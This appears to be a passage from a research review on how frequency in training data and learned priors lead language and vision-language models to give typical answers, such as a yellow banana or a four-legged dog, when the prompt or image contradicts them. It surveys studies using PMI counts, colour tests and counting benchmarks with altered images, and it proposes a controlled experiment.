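Models can also answer from memory even when the prompt only fails to support a conclusion. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, gave LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B pairs of statements and asked whether the first implied the second. They replaced the first statement with an unrelated one about the same people or things, so the right answer was almost always no. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply that he is a politician from Texas.

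The models wrongly answered yes about twice as often (1.9 to 2.2 times) when they had separately labelled the second statement as true. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias and attribute it to statements memorised in pre-training. However, they had no access to the training text and inferred its contents from the models' answers.

They also found a word-frequency bias. When they replaced names with placeholders such as "location X" to keep the models from recalling particular facts, the models wrongly answered yes 1.6 to 2.0 times as often if the first statement's verb phrase was rarer than the second's. Rare words tend to be more specific, and specific statements often imply general ones, as "sprint" implies "run", so the shortcut works often enough to be worth learning. These frequencies are also estimates, averaged from Google's counts of phrases in books from 1950 to 2019.

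In a third experiment they replaced the names in valid inferences with random real names. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the same holds for any other exporter and product. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, 66.5% with names that were rare in a collection of news text and 55.3% with names that were common in it. The other two models also did worst with common names. As with the frequent countries, the models made less use of the prompt when they had more associations with the names in it.

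### Ordinary objects in unusual circumstances

In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) studied typical features, such as lemons being yellow and airplanes being fast, in two families of models with public training data, Pythia and OLMo 3. Their 199 pairs also include stereotypes about nationality and gender. They compared how probable the typical word was after different openings, such as "Airplanes are", "Red airplanes are", "Airplanes with broken engines are" and "Slow airplanes are".

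A model that uses the context should give "fast" a lower probability after "Airplanes with broken engines are" than after "Red airplanes are". The models did so for only 45 to 58% of such pairs (guessing would give 50%). "Fast" should be least likely after "Slow airplanes are", but the models gave it a lower probability there than after the broken-engine prompt for only 10 to 24% of the pairs. This may be partly an artefact, because "slow" brings up the topic of speed and the test measures next-word probabilities rather than answers to a question.

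Mun and colleagues also tested whether frequency in the real training corpora predicts these scores. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were independent. In Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, pairs with a high PMI did slightly better, whereas they should have done worse if strong associations made models ignore the context. The correlations were 0.07 to 0.14, and only the largest model's was statistically significant. Smaller Pythia models showed no relation, and the two OLMo 3 models gave weak results in opposite directions.

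How text states an object's feature may matter more than how often the object and feature are mentioned together. One of the lowest-scoring pairs was "blueberries" and "rich in antioxidants". Of the passages Mun and colleagues sampled for that pair, 67% stated the claim outright without context, compared with 0.7% for the median pair.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) writes captions that give an ordinary object an unexpected attribute and measures how strongly a model's prior persists despite them. It excludes white as a test colour for strawberries because white strawberries exist.

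### Changing the frequency in training

All the frequency results so far are correlations, and frequent facts differ from rare ones in many ways. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the frequencies directly. They trained 163-million-parameter models on text from the OLMo 2 corpus mixed with example comparisons, and asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the corpus, and early in training the models tended to choose the more frequent country regardless of size.

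When Chan and colleagues selected the text so that all countries occurred about equally often, this early preference became much weaker, and the models learned the right answers sooner. When countries occurred at their natural frequencies, the preference faded during training but never quite disappeared. OLMo-2 32B behaved similarly early in training. At its first public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including most of those that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent item is usually the wrong answer.

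This is the most direct evidence that frequency causes an answer bias, but it covers only comparisons, and the prompts contain no contradicting sentence. Selecting text by country also changes its topics, so frequency may not be the only thing that differed.

Mun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on features, using invented words so that the models had no earlier associations with them. They trained models with 68 million parameters on children's stories and added sentences about "pezzdens", which are fast, and "valins", which are poor. The models learned the association well when every added sentence repeated it, but contexts that should have made the feature more likely did so in only 3% of tests. This rose to 62% when the added sentences described circumstances that strengthen or weaken the feature. When the added sentences described only exceptions, such as a pezzden that isn't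 fast, the models largely lost the association.

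## Co-occurrence in image captions and its effect on vision-language models

Vision-language models learn typical attributes from captioned pictures as well as from plain text. Most of the captions come from web pages, and the people who write them tend to leave out the obvious, so the caption of a photograph of yellow bananas often doesn't include the word "yellow". How often an object and its typical attribute occur together can therefore differ widely between captions and pictures. Researchers have mostly counted words, which are easier to count.

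### Pointwise mutual information

Two common words share many captions by chance alone, so a raw count says little about how closely they are associated. PMI corrects for this:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) × p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) is the share of captions that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. If the words were independent, p(x, y) would equal p(x) × p(y) and the PMI would be zero. Suppose a collection has a million captions, 1,000 of which contain "banana". These counts are invented:

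| Word | Captions with the word | Expected with "banana" by chance | Actual number with "banana" | PMI (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 20,000 | 20 | 80 | +1.4 |
| green | 25,000 | 25 | 200 | +2.1 |
| blue | 30,000 | 30 | 3 | −2.3 |
| ripe | 500 | 0.5 | 40 | +4.4 |

"Ripe" appears with "banana" in fewer captions than "yellow" does, but its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "banana" is much higher because "ripe" is rare in other captions. Calculating PMI for a pair that never occurs together would mean taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, so researchers add a small constant to the counts.

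### Rare pairs are harder to recognise

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) tested whether PMI in the training captions predicts what CLIP recognises. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture, researchers write a caption for each candidate, such as "a photo of a banana", and choose the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so it can inherit CLIP's weaknesses.

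Qu and Xie tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. They removed function words from the captions, reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms and kept the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times. They then chose 200,000 word pairs in which one word named a class from ImageNet, a standard set of object categories, and the other named something else a picture can show. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator made an image from the caption. CLIP's task was to name the ImageNet object in each image.

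CLIP's accuracy rose with PMI (correlation 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. For instance, it recognised a banana in a breakfast scene but mistook a muffin balanced on a rifle for a Dutch oven. The correlation must describe averages over groups of images, because the model's answer for a single image is either right or wrong, and a 14-point gap is too small to produce a correlation of 0.97 across individual images. PMI therefore predicts average accuracy well, but not whether the model will get a particular image right. The gap was only slightly smaller for larger models, at 14.8 points for the smallest of four and 13.4 for the largest.

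Qu and Xie acknowledge that image generators also learn from web data, so they may draw unusual combinations badly. Their second experiment avoids part of this problem by starting from real ImageNet photographs. They pasted a small generated picture of another object, at most 10% of the original's size, at a random position in each photograph. CLIP again did worse when the pasted object rarely shared captions with the main one, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points.

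Captions also don't always reflect which objects appear together in images. One of the high-PMI examples is a pot pie on top of a chart, but "pie" and "chart" probably share so many captions because of pie charts.

Qu and Xie then trained CLIP further on photographs with pasted objects. On new photographs of the same kind, the gap shrank from 10 points to 1. On the generated pictures, this training had almost the same effect on the link between PMI and accuracy as training on unedited photographs. The model may have learned to ignore small pasted objects, which would not help with generated scenes where both objects are prominent.

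### The same pattern in LLaVA

To test a full VLM, Qu and Xie trained a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 with a CLIP encoder pretrained on LAION-400M. They also tested the standard version, whose encoder OpenAI trained on private data. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all word pairs in the question and its correct answer. For example, "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman" gives the words "wear", "glasses" and "woman". The gap is again the difference in accuracy between the top and bottom 5%.

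| Questions | Vision encoder's training data | Correlation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images (TextVQA) | LAION-400M | 0.70 | 15 |
| Reading text in images (TextVQA) | OpenAI, private | 0.76 | 10 |
| Open-ended (VQAv2) | LAION-400M | 0.62 | 15 |
| Open-ended (VQAv2) | OpenAI, private | 0.73 | 13 |
| Yes/no (VQAv2) | LAION-400M | 0.80 | 4 |

The LAION counts predicted accuracy about as well for the encoder trained on other data as for the one trained on LAION. Qu and Xie suggest that large web datasets have similar word statistics, which would let researchers study closed models using open data. Alternatively, questions with unusual word combinations may be harder for any model, regardless of its training data. The PMI values also leave out the text that LLaVA's language model was trained on before it was given any images.

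Qu and Xie also report that LLaVA is biased towards "yes" when the words in a question often occur together. The share of "yes" answers rose with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the question's words, with a correlation of 0.77. They measured this only on questions whose right answer was "yes", where more "yes" answers also mean higher accuracy, so the result could reflect either a habit of agreeing or better recognition of familiar scenes. Telling the two apart would require questions whose right answer is "no".

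These results differ from the banana error because CLIP had to name the object, never its attribute, even though some of the second words in the pairs were adjectives. Its wrong answers were also not necessarily typical of anything, so a bias rate would not count an answer like "Dutch oven" for a muffin. The earlier *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) comes closer to the banana error. It found that when VLMs describe pictures and mention objects that aren't there, their descriptions tend to contain objects that often occur together, such as grass and sky. The description then includes something that usually goes with an object but isn't in the picture, like "yellow" for the blue banana, although these are again pairs of objects.

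### Pairs that CLIP has never encountered

A model can also handle a pair of objects that never appeared together in its training data. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched the training data of several CLIP models for 945 kinds of object. They counted an object as present only if the caption named it and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. They then tested the models on photographs of objects that had appeared separately in the training data but never together. The model had to pick the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph.

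CLIP did about as well on new combinations of objects as on familiar ones when it searched for photographs, and slightly worse on new ones when it searched for captions. The frequency of each object on its own predicted success in both cases. Wiedemer and colleagues combined these frequencies with a geometric mean, so a single rare object lowers the score considerably. For example, an object found in a million training examples and one found in a hundred average 10,000.

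This seems to conflict with Qu and Xie's results, but the tests differ. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right item was among CLIP's ten best matches, while Qu and Xie's main score required it to be the best match. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their result to extend to attributes paired with single objects, but they tested only combinations of objects.

### Purple lemons

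Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, showed CLIP pictures of two fruits or vegetables side by side and asked for the colour of one, with five colours to choose from. With a lemon next to an eggplant, CLIP chose "purple" for the lemon and "yellow" for the eggplant. They call this the concept association bias. It seems at first to show the effect of typical colours. The table gives the share of answers on their 494 pictures for CLIP and three other models.

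| Model | Right colour, one object alone | Right colour, two objects | Other object's colour, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93% | 1% | 93% |
| BLIP-2, captioning | 78% | 36% | 56% |
| BLIP-2 with a FlanT5 language model | 98% | 60% | 38% |
| OFA | 88% | 86% | 8% |

CLIP can match a picture of a lemon and an eggplant to "purple lemon" rather than "yellow lemon". Yamada and colleagues suggest this happens because CLIP appears to treat the picture and the sentence as unordered collections of concepts and to look for the best overall match. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour, but not for the eggplant. Because "purple" is closely associated with eggplants, adding it accounts for part of the eggplant too, so "purple lemon" fits the whole picture better. OFA, which learned only by predicting words one after another, rarely made this mistake.

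The error depends on the association between eggplants and purple. When Yamada and colleagues generated images of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant, CLIP chose the right colour 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52% of the time. Neither colour was associated with either object, so CLIP chose between them almost at random.

When a model calls a lemon next to an eggplant purple, the wrong colour comes from another object in the picture. A model that calls a blue banana yellow is instead using a colour it learned in training, and it can make this error with nothing yellow in the picture. Relying more on its prior would help with the first error, because the lemon really is yellow, but the second calls for relying on it less. A picture of a blue banana beside a red tomato could distinguish the two errors, because "yellow" would indicate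 the prior and "red" a mix-up between objects.

Training that reduced CLIP's confusion between two objects' colours may have strengthened its tendency to report typical colours. Yamada and colleagues added a network to CLIP that processes the picture and the question together, and trained it on visual question answering. In the better of two versions, correct answers rose from 1% to 35% for pairs of objects in their usual colours. For pairs in unnatural colours, correct answers fell from 44% to 22%, and 71% of answers were colours that neither object had. The researchers suggest that the extra training taught the model which colours objects usually have. The evidence is modest, because choosing randomly among the five colours would give an absent colour 60% of the time, and an absent colour isn't always the typical one.

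### Learning rare pairs from their parts

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* argues that a model can learn a colour and an object separately and combine them. If so, how often the two appear together should matter little, as long as each is common. Colour words are common in captions: "black" occurs in 3.2% of those in LAION-2B, a large image-caption dataset, and "white" in 3%. The researchers left colour out of their experiments for this reason, so they didn't test the argument.

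Yamada and colleagues tested CLIP on images of single fruits and vegetables. It named the colour correctly about 80% of the time when the colour was unnatural, compared with 93% when it was natural, so most of its ability carries over to rare pairs of object and colour. The rarity of the pairs may explain the remaining gap, but so could the type of image, since the natural pictures were photographs and the unnatural ones came from an image generator.

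Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, examined when vision models can recognise combinations they were not trained on. They found that most combinations of nouns and adjectives never occur in LAION-400M, even when both words are common. "Melted apple", for example, is rare or missing. They then trained image classifiers from scratch on simple pictures, controlling which combinations appeared. With four colours and four shapes, a model might train on eight of the sixteen combinations, with each colour and each shape in two of them, and be tested on the other eight.

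Adding more colours, shapes and combinations helped the networks with new combinations, but adding more pictures of the same combinations did not. With enough variety, the networks represented an object roughly as a sum of vectors, such as one for "blue" plus one for "banana". Uselis and colleagues prove that when representations have this structure, two combinations per colour and per shape are enough to handle all the rest. Large pre-trained models, including CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests they only partly have this structure.

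Number words are a harder case than colour words. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* found words related to counting in 8.8% of LAION-2B captions, but a manual check suggested that only 1.7% give a count of something visible in the picture. Across 32 versions of CLIP trained on up to two billion image-caption pairs, more training improved counting so slowly that reaching human performance would require several orders of magnitude more computation. The scarcity of captions that count visible things may partly explain why VLMs do worse on altered leg counts than on altered colours.

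The researchers also changed the frequency directly by further training the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on two sets of about 26,000 examples, one with 39% counting examples and one with 6.9%. Accuracy at counting objects in photographs rose from 49.8% to 54.4% with the first set and to 50.7% with the second. More counting examples therefore improved counting by a few points, but this doesn't show that examples of four-legged animals cause a model to report four legs when the picture has five.

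### Whether frequency causes the typical answer

The caption studies above show that CLIP and LLaVA do worse, on average, with things that rarely occur together. They don't test the claim about the blue banana, that the more often a model's training data pair an object with an attribute, the more often the model will report that attribute when the image contradicts it. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often the data pair each object with the attribute with the model's bias rate for that object on counterfactual images.

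*ReactBench* (2026) builds its test set by counting attributes in annotated pictures and calculating the share of an object's instances that have each one. If 60 of 100 annotated bananas are yellow, yellow has a share of 0.6. An attribute can be edited if it is among the object's three most common, has a share of at least 0.2 and occurs with the object at least 50 times. The researchers then replace it with a rarer one to make a counterfactual image. They use the counts to choose the edits, and the counts come from the annotations, not from the training data of the VLMs being tested.

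Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, have the other half, a link between a model's expectation and its errors. They gave five VLMs a picture and a sentence with a gap, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In this example the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball. The researchers first measured how strongly the text alone favoured the model's own guess:

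prior score = P(guess) / [ P(guess) + P(right word) ]

If the text alone gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.05, the score is 0.92. Across 2,839 items, all five VLMs made more wrong completions when the score was higher. This is good evidence that a VLM's expectations from text affect its answers about pictures. But the score is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so it can't show whether the expectation came from frequency in the training data. In the example, volleyball is also visible elsewhere in the picture, so a wrong answer of "volleyball" could come from either the text expectation or the image.

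Evidence from text-only models partly links frequency in the training data to the models' answers, but the correlations are weak for individual facts, and Chan and colleagues' experiment with altered frequencies covered only comparisons. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* that frequency counts are missing for most VLMs.

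Even a strong correlation between counts and bias rates would have several possible explanations. An object that appears in one colour in most pictures tends to have that colour in the world, in text and in human-written training questions, and a VLM could have learned the colour from any of these. Common objects are also easier to recognise, and a model can't apply a prior about an object it fails to recognise. Frequency is therefore a plausible cause of typical answers, but the support is indirect, and none of these studies has isolated its effect.

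### An experiment that would settle it

The decisive experiment needs training data that researchers can read in full, counts of the object-attribute pairs, and several models whose training data differ only in those counts. Researchers should count the pairs separately in text, captions and pictures. People would have to check a sample of the pictures by eye, because captions often omit the typical colour.

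Suppose researchers train several models on objects with no usual colour, such as mugs and umbrellas. In one model's data, 90% of the mugs are yellow and 10% are blue. In another's, 99% are yellow, and in a third's, 99.9%. The total number of mugs stays the same, as do the overall numbers of yellow and blue things. Other models train with the colours swapped, to rule out an effect specific to yellow. The captions mention the colour in some versions and omit it in others, which separates the effect of the words from that of the pictures.

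The researchers then show every model clear pictures of blue mugs and ask "What colour is this mug?" For a model that learns the proportions exactly, the prior odds for yellow are 9 to 1 at 90%, 99 to 1 at 99% and 999 to 1 at 99.9%. According to the odds formula, each step should therefore raise the logit of "yellow" relative to "blue" by about 2.3 or 2.4, if the evidence from the picture stays the same. A bias rate that rises with the share of yellow mugs would show that frequency causes typical answers. A flat bias rate would point to another cause, such as the way models learn to answer questions. Uselis and colleagues' results suggest also varying the number of mug colours, because variety may matter more than the share of the most common colour.

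Researchers have already trained models under this degree of control for other purposes. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on data in which they controlled the mix of image styles and the exposure to each class of object. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, ran more than 100 experiments using 500,000 GPU-hours. They trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on chosen kinds of text, connected them to a vision encoder and tested the resulting VLMs on sixteen public benchmarks. The choice of text changed the results, but these benchmarks test general visual ability and don't test whether a model reports what it sees when an image contradicts an object's typical attribute.

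Han and colleagues used an existing vision encoder that had already learned from captioned pictures of ordinary objects. Invented objects would avoid that problem, as Mun and colleagues' invented words did for text. Researchers could add pictures of the new objects to the training of an existing VLM, which would cost far less than training one from scratch. However, an association learned late from a few thousand examples may not compete with the image in the same way as one the model has seen throughout its training.

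## Counting tests: familiar objects with the wrong number of parts

VLMs give the typical answer especially often when asked how many parts an object has. If a picture shows a dog with five legs, many answer "four". Counts are also easy to score, because a number is either right or wrong, whereas people can disagree about whether a mango is yellow or orange.

Two studies provide most of the evidence. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of early 2025 on VLMBias, a test set they built. The autumn 2026 version of *CounterCount* uses newer models and pairs every altered picture with an ordinary one that is otherwise nearly identical.

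### Seven kinds of altered picture

Vo and colleagues chose subjects whose usual number of parts any large model should know. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini for a list of 100 well-known animal species, had an image generator draw each one from the side, and then had it add a leg. People discarded the unclear pictures, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The researchers similarly altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, for example by giving an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. The full set has 1,392 images, counting each picture at three sizes.

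The questions did not name the subject. Each model answered both "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal". Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini wrote out reasoning before they answered, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 answered directly.

On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models identified every subject and gave the right number for each. On the altered set, they were right 17.05% of the time, and 75.70% of their answers were the typical number. The table averages the five models.

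| Pictures | What the researchers changed | Correct | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | The number of rings, stripes or similar elements | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% | 93.5% |
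| Optical illusions | Half unaltered, half with the right answer reversed | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The overall averages mix different kinds of test. The illusions come with yes/no questions, such as whether two circles are the same size, which have only one wrong answer, so the last column for that row is the error rate. The models were right on 78.0% of the unaltered illusions and 23.7% of the altered ones, which suggests that they recalled the well-known answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception and did better on the altered illusions. On the tests other than the illusions and grids, the models were right 9.2% of the time and gave the typical answer 87.5% of the time.

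The grids test an expectation that comes from the picture itself. Each grid has 6 to 12 cells per side, and each cell contains circles or tally marks. Their number rises from one at the edge to a maximum in the centre, so the surrounding cells show how many a given cell should contain. The researchers changed the number in one cell and asked models how many circles or marks it had. Of the wrong answers, 56% were the number that would have fit the pattern.

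Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so the models can't have learned the expected number for a cell in training. The result suggests that VLMs also fill in a region from its surroundings. But the models may instead have looked at a neighbouring cell by mistake, which would often give the pattern's answer too because cells at the same distance from the edge contain the same number.

Several checks suggest that the low scores do not come from the wording or the image size. When asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" or the equivalent for other subjects, the models were right on every unaltered picture but on only 25.1% of the altered ones. Tripling the image width from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%. When shown the normal and altered animals side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered "no" 11.8% of the time,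 far less often than if they had guessed.

The errors are also stable. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on every question, and on average 93% of the answers to a question agreed. The models reported an average confidence of 91% but were right only 18% of the time.

### Matched pairs and newer models

*CounterCount* uses Google's Nano-Banana image generator to draw an ordinary picture, then change the number of one part while keeping the viewpoint, background and lighting the same. People checked every pair and had the generator redo those that failed. The 554 pairs cover 379 subjects in seventeen categories. The changed images include a giraffe with five heads and a car with six wheels.

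Each altered picture also comes with a region mask, which marks the pixels that matter for the count. The mask is the overlap between a segmentation program's outline of the object and boxes the researchers drew around the altered parts. They then identified the visual tokens that cover those pixels so they could measure a model's attention to them.

The main test is multiple choice. For a parrot with four legs, the options are two, three, four and five, in random order. Sixteen models took the test with reasoning switched off. They averaged 91.6% on factual images and 49.5% on counterfactual ones, but accuracy varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy on factual images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on counterfactual ones. Two open models did better on counterfactual images, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna, released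 in July 2026, also scored below the best open models.

People were right on 98.9% of the factual and 97.5% of the counterfactual images. One person answering alone would probably score lower, because each answer is the majority vote of 25 people. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they had reason to expect unusual numbers of parts. But Vo and colleagues found similar accuracy with single answers. After viewing an altered animal for two seconds, people counted its legs correctly 93.8% of the time.

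### What the bias rate can separate

A wrong count can come from the prior or from poor counting, and accuracy alone can't separate them. The bias rate helps because the two causes predict different errors. A model that counts badly should give a variety of wrong numbers, while a model that relies on its prior should keep giving the same one. The bias rate divides the typical answers by all answers. Dividing them by the wrong answers alone shows how concentrated the errors are:

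typical share of errors = typical answers / wrong answers

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 50 right. The first gives the typical count 40 times and other wrong numbers 10 times, so its bias rate is 40% and 80% of its errors are the typical count. The second gives the typical count 10 times and other wrong numbers 40 times, so its bias rate is 10% and 20% of its errors are the typical count. The models are equally accurate, but only the first seems to rely on its prior.

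In *CounterCount*, 39.1% of the answers on counterfactual images were the typical count and 11.4% were other wrong numbers, so the typical count made up 77% of the errors. If a model picked at random among the three wrong options, it would make up 33%. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the result. When the models completed a sentence instead, 46.8% of their answers were correct and 39.3% were the typical count, which made up 74% of the errors.

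The researchers kept most counts low, which strengthens the inference because VLMs count less accurately as the number of objects grows. Even so, accuracy on counterfactual images fell from 69% with two of the part in question to 20% with seven or more. Accuracy on factual images did not decline in this way, since a model can answer from its prior without counting. A high score on factual images is therefore poor evidence that a model can count.

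For bugs, accuracy was 20% and the bias rate was 73%, compared with 82% and 9% for housing. Insects have six legs and spiders eight, so the pictures of bugs combine a strong prior with a number of legs that is hard to count.

### Missing parts and extra parts

Many altered pictures show only one part more or fewer than normal. All the mammals in VLMBias have one extra leg, so a model that overlooks a leg gives the typical answer by accident. Some of the 94% of typical answers for animals may therefore come from ordinary undercounting.

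Images with missing parts help test whether models give typical answers because they undercount, since the typical number is then higher than the number in the picture. In *CounterCount*, the bias rate was 64 to 67% for images with parts removed, such as a four-legged animal missing a leg, and 22 to 36% for images with parts added. If undercounting caused most of the typical answers, the rate would be higher for added parts.

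A missing leg is also easier to attribute to the viewing angle than an extra one. In ordinary side views, one leg is often hidden behind another, so "four" is the right answer even when only three are visible. VLMs may have learned to assume a hidden leg. Relying on this prior is reasonable when something could hide the leg, but the researchers checked that the relevant parts were fully visible, and people hardly ever made the mistake.

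### Where the inference is weak

A high bias rate shows which answer a model falls back on, but not why. Under the odds formula, the cause could be too much weight on the prior or too little evidence from the picture. People get too little evidence when they see a picture only briefly. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people pictures of normal and altered animals for 0.2 to 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, the participants were right on 50.0% of the altered animals and gave the typical number for 34.4%. About 69% of their errors were therefore typical, not far below the models' 77% in *CounterCount*, but it would be wrong to conclude that they ignored the pictures.

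*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the internal features that led a VLM to report five fingers on a hand with six. The logit for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1, and the researchers found no feature that represented six objects. A feature for the appearance of a hand activated "five" directly. The researchers could not tell whether the vision encoder had represented the sixth finger too weakly or the rest of the network had ignored it. In another model, Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the encoder's output to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, so the cause of the error may differ between models and pictures.

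Some models also count badly when there is no prior. LLaVA-OneVision was right only 65.5% of the time when it had to distinguish four plain rectangles from five, where guessing gives 50%. With animals, the prior lowered its accuracy to 49.7%, because the model answered "four" for nearly all of them.

Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini one normal and one altered animal as solved examples, with a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the typical number fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Nearly 79% of the answers were now some other wrong number. The model had stopped relying on its prior but still couldn't count the legs, or perhaps it guessed a number that seemed unusual enough. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%.

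A bias rate is good evidence that the prior determines which wrong answer the model gives, but weaker evidence that the model would have answered correctly without the prior.

### Removing or blurring the surroundings

If recognising the object triggers the typical answer, hiding the rest of the object should improve accuracy. Vo and colleagues isolated the target in the photographs with a segmentation program and used code to remove or change the surroundings in the drawn pictures. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

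Typical answers fell by about 41 points, but correct answers rose by only about half as much, and other wrong answers rose from 7 to 27%. Without the surroundings, the models relied less on the prior but often miscounted, which again suggests that both causes contribute.

In *CounterCount*, the researchers kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, including the rest of the object. Accuracy rose by only 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8. They point out that the parts often reveal the object, because a leg or feather suggests a bird, and that blurring more would make it unclear whether the parts belong to one animal or several.

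The gain in VLMBias may be larger partly because the models started from a much lower score. The average also includes the grids, where removing the surroundings removes the pattern that creates the expectation. A cut-out is also a simpler picture than a blurred one, so some of the gain could come from easier counting. Both results still support the same conclusion, since none of the changes gave the models new information about the parts.

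### Naming the object

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of the object's name. When Vo and colleagues wrote the name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above the shoe with four stripes, accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%, and reasoning models lost more accuracy than the others. *CounterCount* removed the name from the question by changing "this parrot" to "this animal", and neither accuracy nor the bias rate changed noticeably.

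The position of the name could explain part of the difference, since text inside a picture can itself distract a VLM. But it doesn't resolve the disagreement, because accuracy also fell when Vo and colleagues put the name in the question, for instance by changing "this puzzle" to "this Sudoku puzzle". They tested this only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini, whose average accuracy dropped from 18.4% to 13.7%.

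Most of the loss came from chess pieces, where accuracy fell from 26.6% to 9.0%, and flags, where it fell from 14.2% to 7.5%. Accuracy on animals stayed at 0.1%, so it could hardly have fallen. Names therefore reduced accuracy most on subjects the models had sometimes counted correctly. The loss was also about three times as large for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, as for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The *CounterCount* models, by contrast, had reasoning switched off.

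Accuracy in CounterCount was near 50% and could have moved either way, so such a floor does not explain the lack of an effect there. Its pictures are mostly realistic images of a single familiar object, such as a parrot, that is identifiable from the picture alone, so naming it probably adds little. The name may matter more for a chessboard, where a model that reasons can either count the pieces or recall how many a game starts with. In Xie and Alanwar's test with recoloured objects, naming the object lowered the probability of the visible colour only slightly, which puts the result between the other two.

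CounterCount's results support the claim that the picture is enough to trigger the typical answer. CounterCount goes further and concludes that the knowledge behind the error must come from the vision side. But the association between parrots and two legs could still be stored in the language model, which receives visual tokens that represent a parrot even when the question doesn't contain the word.

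### Warnings, reasoning and tools

Telling a model to look carefully helps a little. *CounterCount* tested a prompt warning that some images were altered and telling the models to count only what they saw. The models' accuracy on counterfactual images rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%. People scored 97.5% without the warning and 97.8% with it. In VLMBias, an instruction not to assume anything from prior knowledge added 1.9 points, and a request to double-check the answer added 2.7. Asking the models to locate each leg before counting added 0.7 points on the animals.

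Solved examples had mixed effects. Showing one normal and one altered animal, without the hint, raised accuracy from 9.5 to 25.3% for GPT-4.1 and from 0.2 to 1.8% for o4-mini. Some of o4-mini's written answers included doubts about whether the examples were labeled correctly. Wang and colleagues also test solved examples on animals with the wrong number of legs.

Vo and colleagues sorted the reasoning models' answers by the number of tokens used. Accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning to about 40% and then declined, while the bias rate kept falling. The o3 model did not reason at all in 36.1% of its answers. The researchers call the decline overthinking, but they did not control how long the models reasoned. Models may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them, which would produce the same curve.

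CounterCount's comparison is cleaner because the same four models answered the same questions with reasoning on and off. With reasoning, accuracy on counterfactual images rose by 3.8 points and the bias rate fell by 3.2. These are single runs, so the results for individual models could vary. Reasoning seems to help more with counting in general. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) reports gains of 10.6 to 15.4 points for the Qwen3.5 models on a benchmark of twenty counting tasks. Many of those tasks require several steps, such as comparing two groups, and only one uses pictures that contradict a familiar object's usual number of parts.

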